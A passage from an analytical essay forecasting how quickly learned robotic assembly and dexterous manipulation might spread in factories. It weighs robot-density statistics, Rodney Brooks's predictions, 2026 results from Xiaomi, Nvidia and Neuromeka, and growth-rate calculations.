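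The statistics are more useful for showing how unevenly ordinary robots have spread. In November 2026 the federation reported 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea and 152 worldwide, a sevenfold difference. (Müller had given a world average of 177 for 2024. The federation describes the lower figure as a rise, so it has evidently changed its method.) Factories outside a few countries could install many more conventional robots before they ran out of jobs that robots can do without learning.

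### How earlier technologies spread

Collaborative robots were still rare several years after they went on sale. Universal Robots, one of the main suppliers, had sold more than 8,000 by the end of 2015. That equals about 0.5% of the 1.6 million industrial robots then in use, a total from the International Federation of Robotics' *Market Presentation and Executive Roundtable* (2024).

Force-sensing arms have taken longer. About three decades after they appeared, manufacturers told Sanneman and colleagues that they used the arms for loose-fitting parts, and one still found machine vision too fragile. These examples suggest that a factory technology can be on sale for decades and remain confined to easy cases, though they don't give a clear number of years from first sale to common use.

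Brooks gives two examples from outside the factory. In 1987 he first watched a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. By August 2026, 39 years later, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco, a small fraction of the city's cars. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks also recalls contributing in the 1980s to a field that took thirty years to start becoming practical and that drones and mobile robots now depend on.

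Learned insertion worked in a laboratory in 2017, when IBM and Yaskawa researchers used it to put a steel peg into a very tight hole. A twenty-year cycle from then would end in 2037, but Brooks's examples are weak evidence for a cycle of that length because he chose them and could have chosen faster ones. When a reader of his essay asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always believe their own time is different, which may be true but does not answer the question.

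### Reasons to expect a long wait

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists Brooks's 2018 forecast that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. That forecast was still open when he reviewed the list in the summer of 2026. In March 2025 he made a harsher prediction, later published on his blog in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, that usable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has since added that robot hands could improve markedly and still fit this description.

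He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. Their videos mostly show a slow pinch between two fingers. A person can pick up an object without looking at it, or hold several small parts in one hand while turning one of them. Someone fitting a wiring harness behind a dashboard uses that kind of skill all day, so the forecast gives serious reason to doubt that robots will soon do most manual assembly. It hardly applies to automating a single station, since Neuromeka's robot inserted cables with an ordinary gripper.

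Brooks scores his own predictions, and he concludes that those he made in 2018 held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. Many of them give a "no earlier than" date, which a cautious person can get right by choosing a distant year. In 2026 he scored two robotics predictions as correct 18 months early: that no robot would physically help elderly people with several daily tasks before 2028, and that no robot would carry parcels from a van into the house before then. Both seem likely to hold, but neither required him to predict when something would succeed.

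He also did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, and part of his January 2026 case against humanoids was soon out of date. He wrote then that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work and ran for minutes on a battery. By November, two of Xiaomi's robots had sorted parts for eight hours, with two stops to charge.

The work of integrating robots into a factory is a less speculative reason for delay. Müller writes that the share of companies using robots is "still rather small" and that the engineering around the robot, such as vision and process design, often stops smaller firms from buying one. There are often too few system integrators to supply that engineering, and a better learned control policy shortens only part of their work.

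The last fraction of reliability could be slow too, although Xiaomi's figures leave room for doubt. Its failure rate on the nut task fell from 9.8% to 2% between March and July 2026, a factor of 4.9 in four months. Reaching 0.1% requires another factor of 20. At the same pace that would take

4 × ln 20 / ln 4.9 ≈ 7.5 months

and Xiaomi would get there around March 2027. Two measurements are a flimsy basis for a trend, and Xiaomi did not publish the cycle time for the July result. Improvement also tends to slow down because engineers fix the common failures first. To observe ten failures at a 2% failure rate, they need about 500 cycles, or 11 hours at Xiaomi's pace. At 0.1% they need 10,000 cycles, about 13 days of two-shift work for each round of fixes.

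A company with a robot on a live line could go through many thirteen-day rounds in a year, though. The bigger difficulty is that the remaining failures may come from a new batch of nuts or a worn fixture, which the robot can't practise on until they appear.

### Reasons to expect a shorter one

Adapting a robot to a new task now takes much less data. In 2017 the IBM and Yaskawa team trained its networks from scratch for each configuration of peg and plate. In 2026 Nvidia's GR00T 2 averaged 95% success across 50 tasks with five demonstrations of each. Engineers can start much closer to a working policy than they could a few years ago, although these were not factory assembly tasks and 95% is too low for most stations.

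Hardware has improved as well. In his talk slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) called this a "golden age" for putting robots to work. Small cameras became cheap because of phones, strong motors and batteries because of electric scooters, and control chips because of household appliances. A $3 processor now outperforms the main processor of a robot from 15 years earlier. Brooks is therefore optimistic about robots, though he is pessimistic about robot hands. People who quote him on humanoids tend not to mention that he holds both views.

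Companies also have far more money than their predecessors did. Skild has raised more than $2 billion, about eight times what Vicarious raised in its 12 years. Investors in Skild's January 2026 round, which valued it at more than $14 billion, included Samsung, LG and Schneider Electric, all of which run factories and could become customers. The money can pay for the years of unprofitable installations that exhausted earlier start-ups, though it doesn't by itself make robots reliable. It could also run out if sales don't justify the valuation.

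The results from 2026 are the best argument for a shorter wait. Neuromeka's robot completed 99.4% of its cable operations on a live line, Nvidia's robots finished more than 95% of busbar jobs, and Xiaomi's loaded nuts with a 98% success rate. None of these stations has yet met every requirement of a production deployment, but the robots were attempting jobs that people normally do, whereas the companies of 2018 to 2022 mostly ended up in warehouses.

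### Who made the forecasts

Most people who publish forecasts about factory robots have a commercial interest in the technology. Tutova reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade show in January 2026 that "the ChatGPT moment for physical AI is nearly here". In May, the International Federation of Robotics ruled out mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near and medium term, but expected wide use of AI with conventional industrial robots within five to ten years.

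| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | January 2018 | Dexterous hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Little obvious gain |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Robot dexterity far below human hands beyond 2036 | His company Robust AI, which sells wheeled robots |
| Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | A breakthrough in physical AI is near | Nvidia, which sells the computing and owns part of Skild |
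| International Federation of Robotics | May 2026 | AI in wide use with conventional robots by 2031 to 2036 | Its members, many of which make conventional robots |
| International Federation of Robotics | September 2026 | 655,000 robots installed in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 | The same members |
| Neike, Siemens | October 2026 | Factory automation rising from 30–40% to 70–80% | Siemens, which sells automation |

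The federation has an interest in its forecasts, but its record on total installations is good, though its forecasts have been slightly low. In 2024 it forecast 541,000 installations for that year, and the count was 542,076. For 2025 it forecast 555,000 in the 2024 edition of its report and 575,000 in the 2025 edition, and the actual number was above 600,000. But predicting next year's sales of an established product is much easier than predicting a new use for it. The federation's five-to-ten-year forecast also covers AI of any kind, so vision software on picking robots could make it come true even if no factory used learned insertion.

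Huang's forecast is too vague to check. Neike's, as reported, has no year, so it can't be proved wrong. Elon Musk gave specific dates for Tesla's Optimus and missed them.

### From one station to half a million

Success at a single difficult station is the easiest event to forecast. Neuromeka, Nvidia and Xiaomi could each plausibly close the remaining gap with a year or two of engineering, and a company may already have done so in private. To copy its station to other sites, a supplier has to find factories with nearly the same job. That is realistic for server trays or car parts, which large manufacturers build in several plants, and five to ten years seems a reasonable guess there. Small-lot assembly doesn't offer the same job across several plants.

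The wait for wide use depends mostly on the growth rate. Suppose robots do learned assembly at 1,000 stations today, which is probably generous, and wide use means 500,000, a tenth of the robots now in factories. If the number grows by a fraction g each year, the wait in years is

ln 500 / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth | Precedent | Years to reach 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Industrial robots in use, 2019 to 2024 | 60 |
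| 38% | Falcon 9 launches over eight years, by Brooks's calculation | 19 |
| 100% | None offered; the number doubles every year | 9 |

Annual growth of 11% is too low an estimate for a new product, because industrial robots were already common in 2019 and a small base can grow faster. Brooks considers 38% very high for any complex technology, and doubling every year for nine years would be faster still. 500,000 stations would almost certainly fall well short of most manual assembly, so even at the fastest of these rates, learned manipulation would not reach that level until the second half of the 2030s at the earliest.

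The number of available engineers might limit growth. Robot supply should be sufficient, since the federation expects factories to install 806,000 arms in 2029 alone. At 38% growth, suppliers would have to add about 138,000 stations in the final year. If each station takes two engineers three months, they would need 69,000 full-time engineers. If one engineer can set up a station in two weeks, about 5,300 would be enough. Suppliers such as Neuromeka and Skild could narrow the range of forecasts considerably by publishing how many weeks of engineering their second and tenth stations took.
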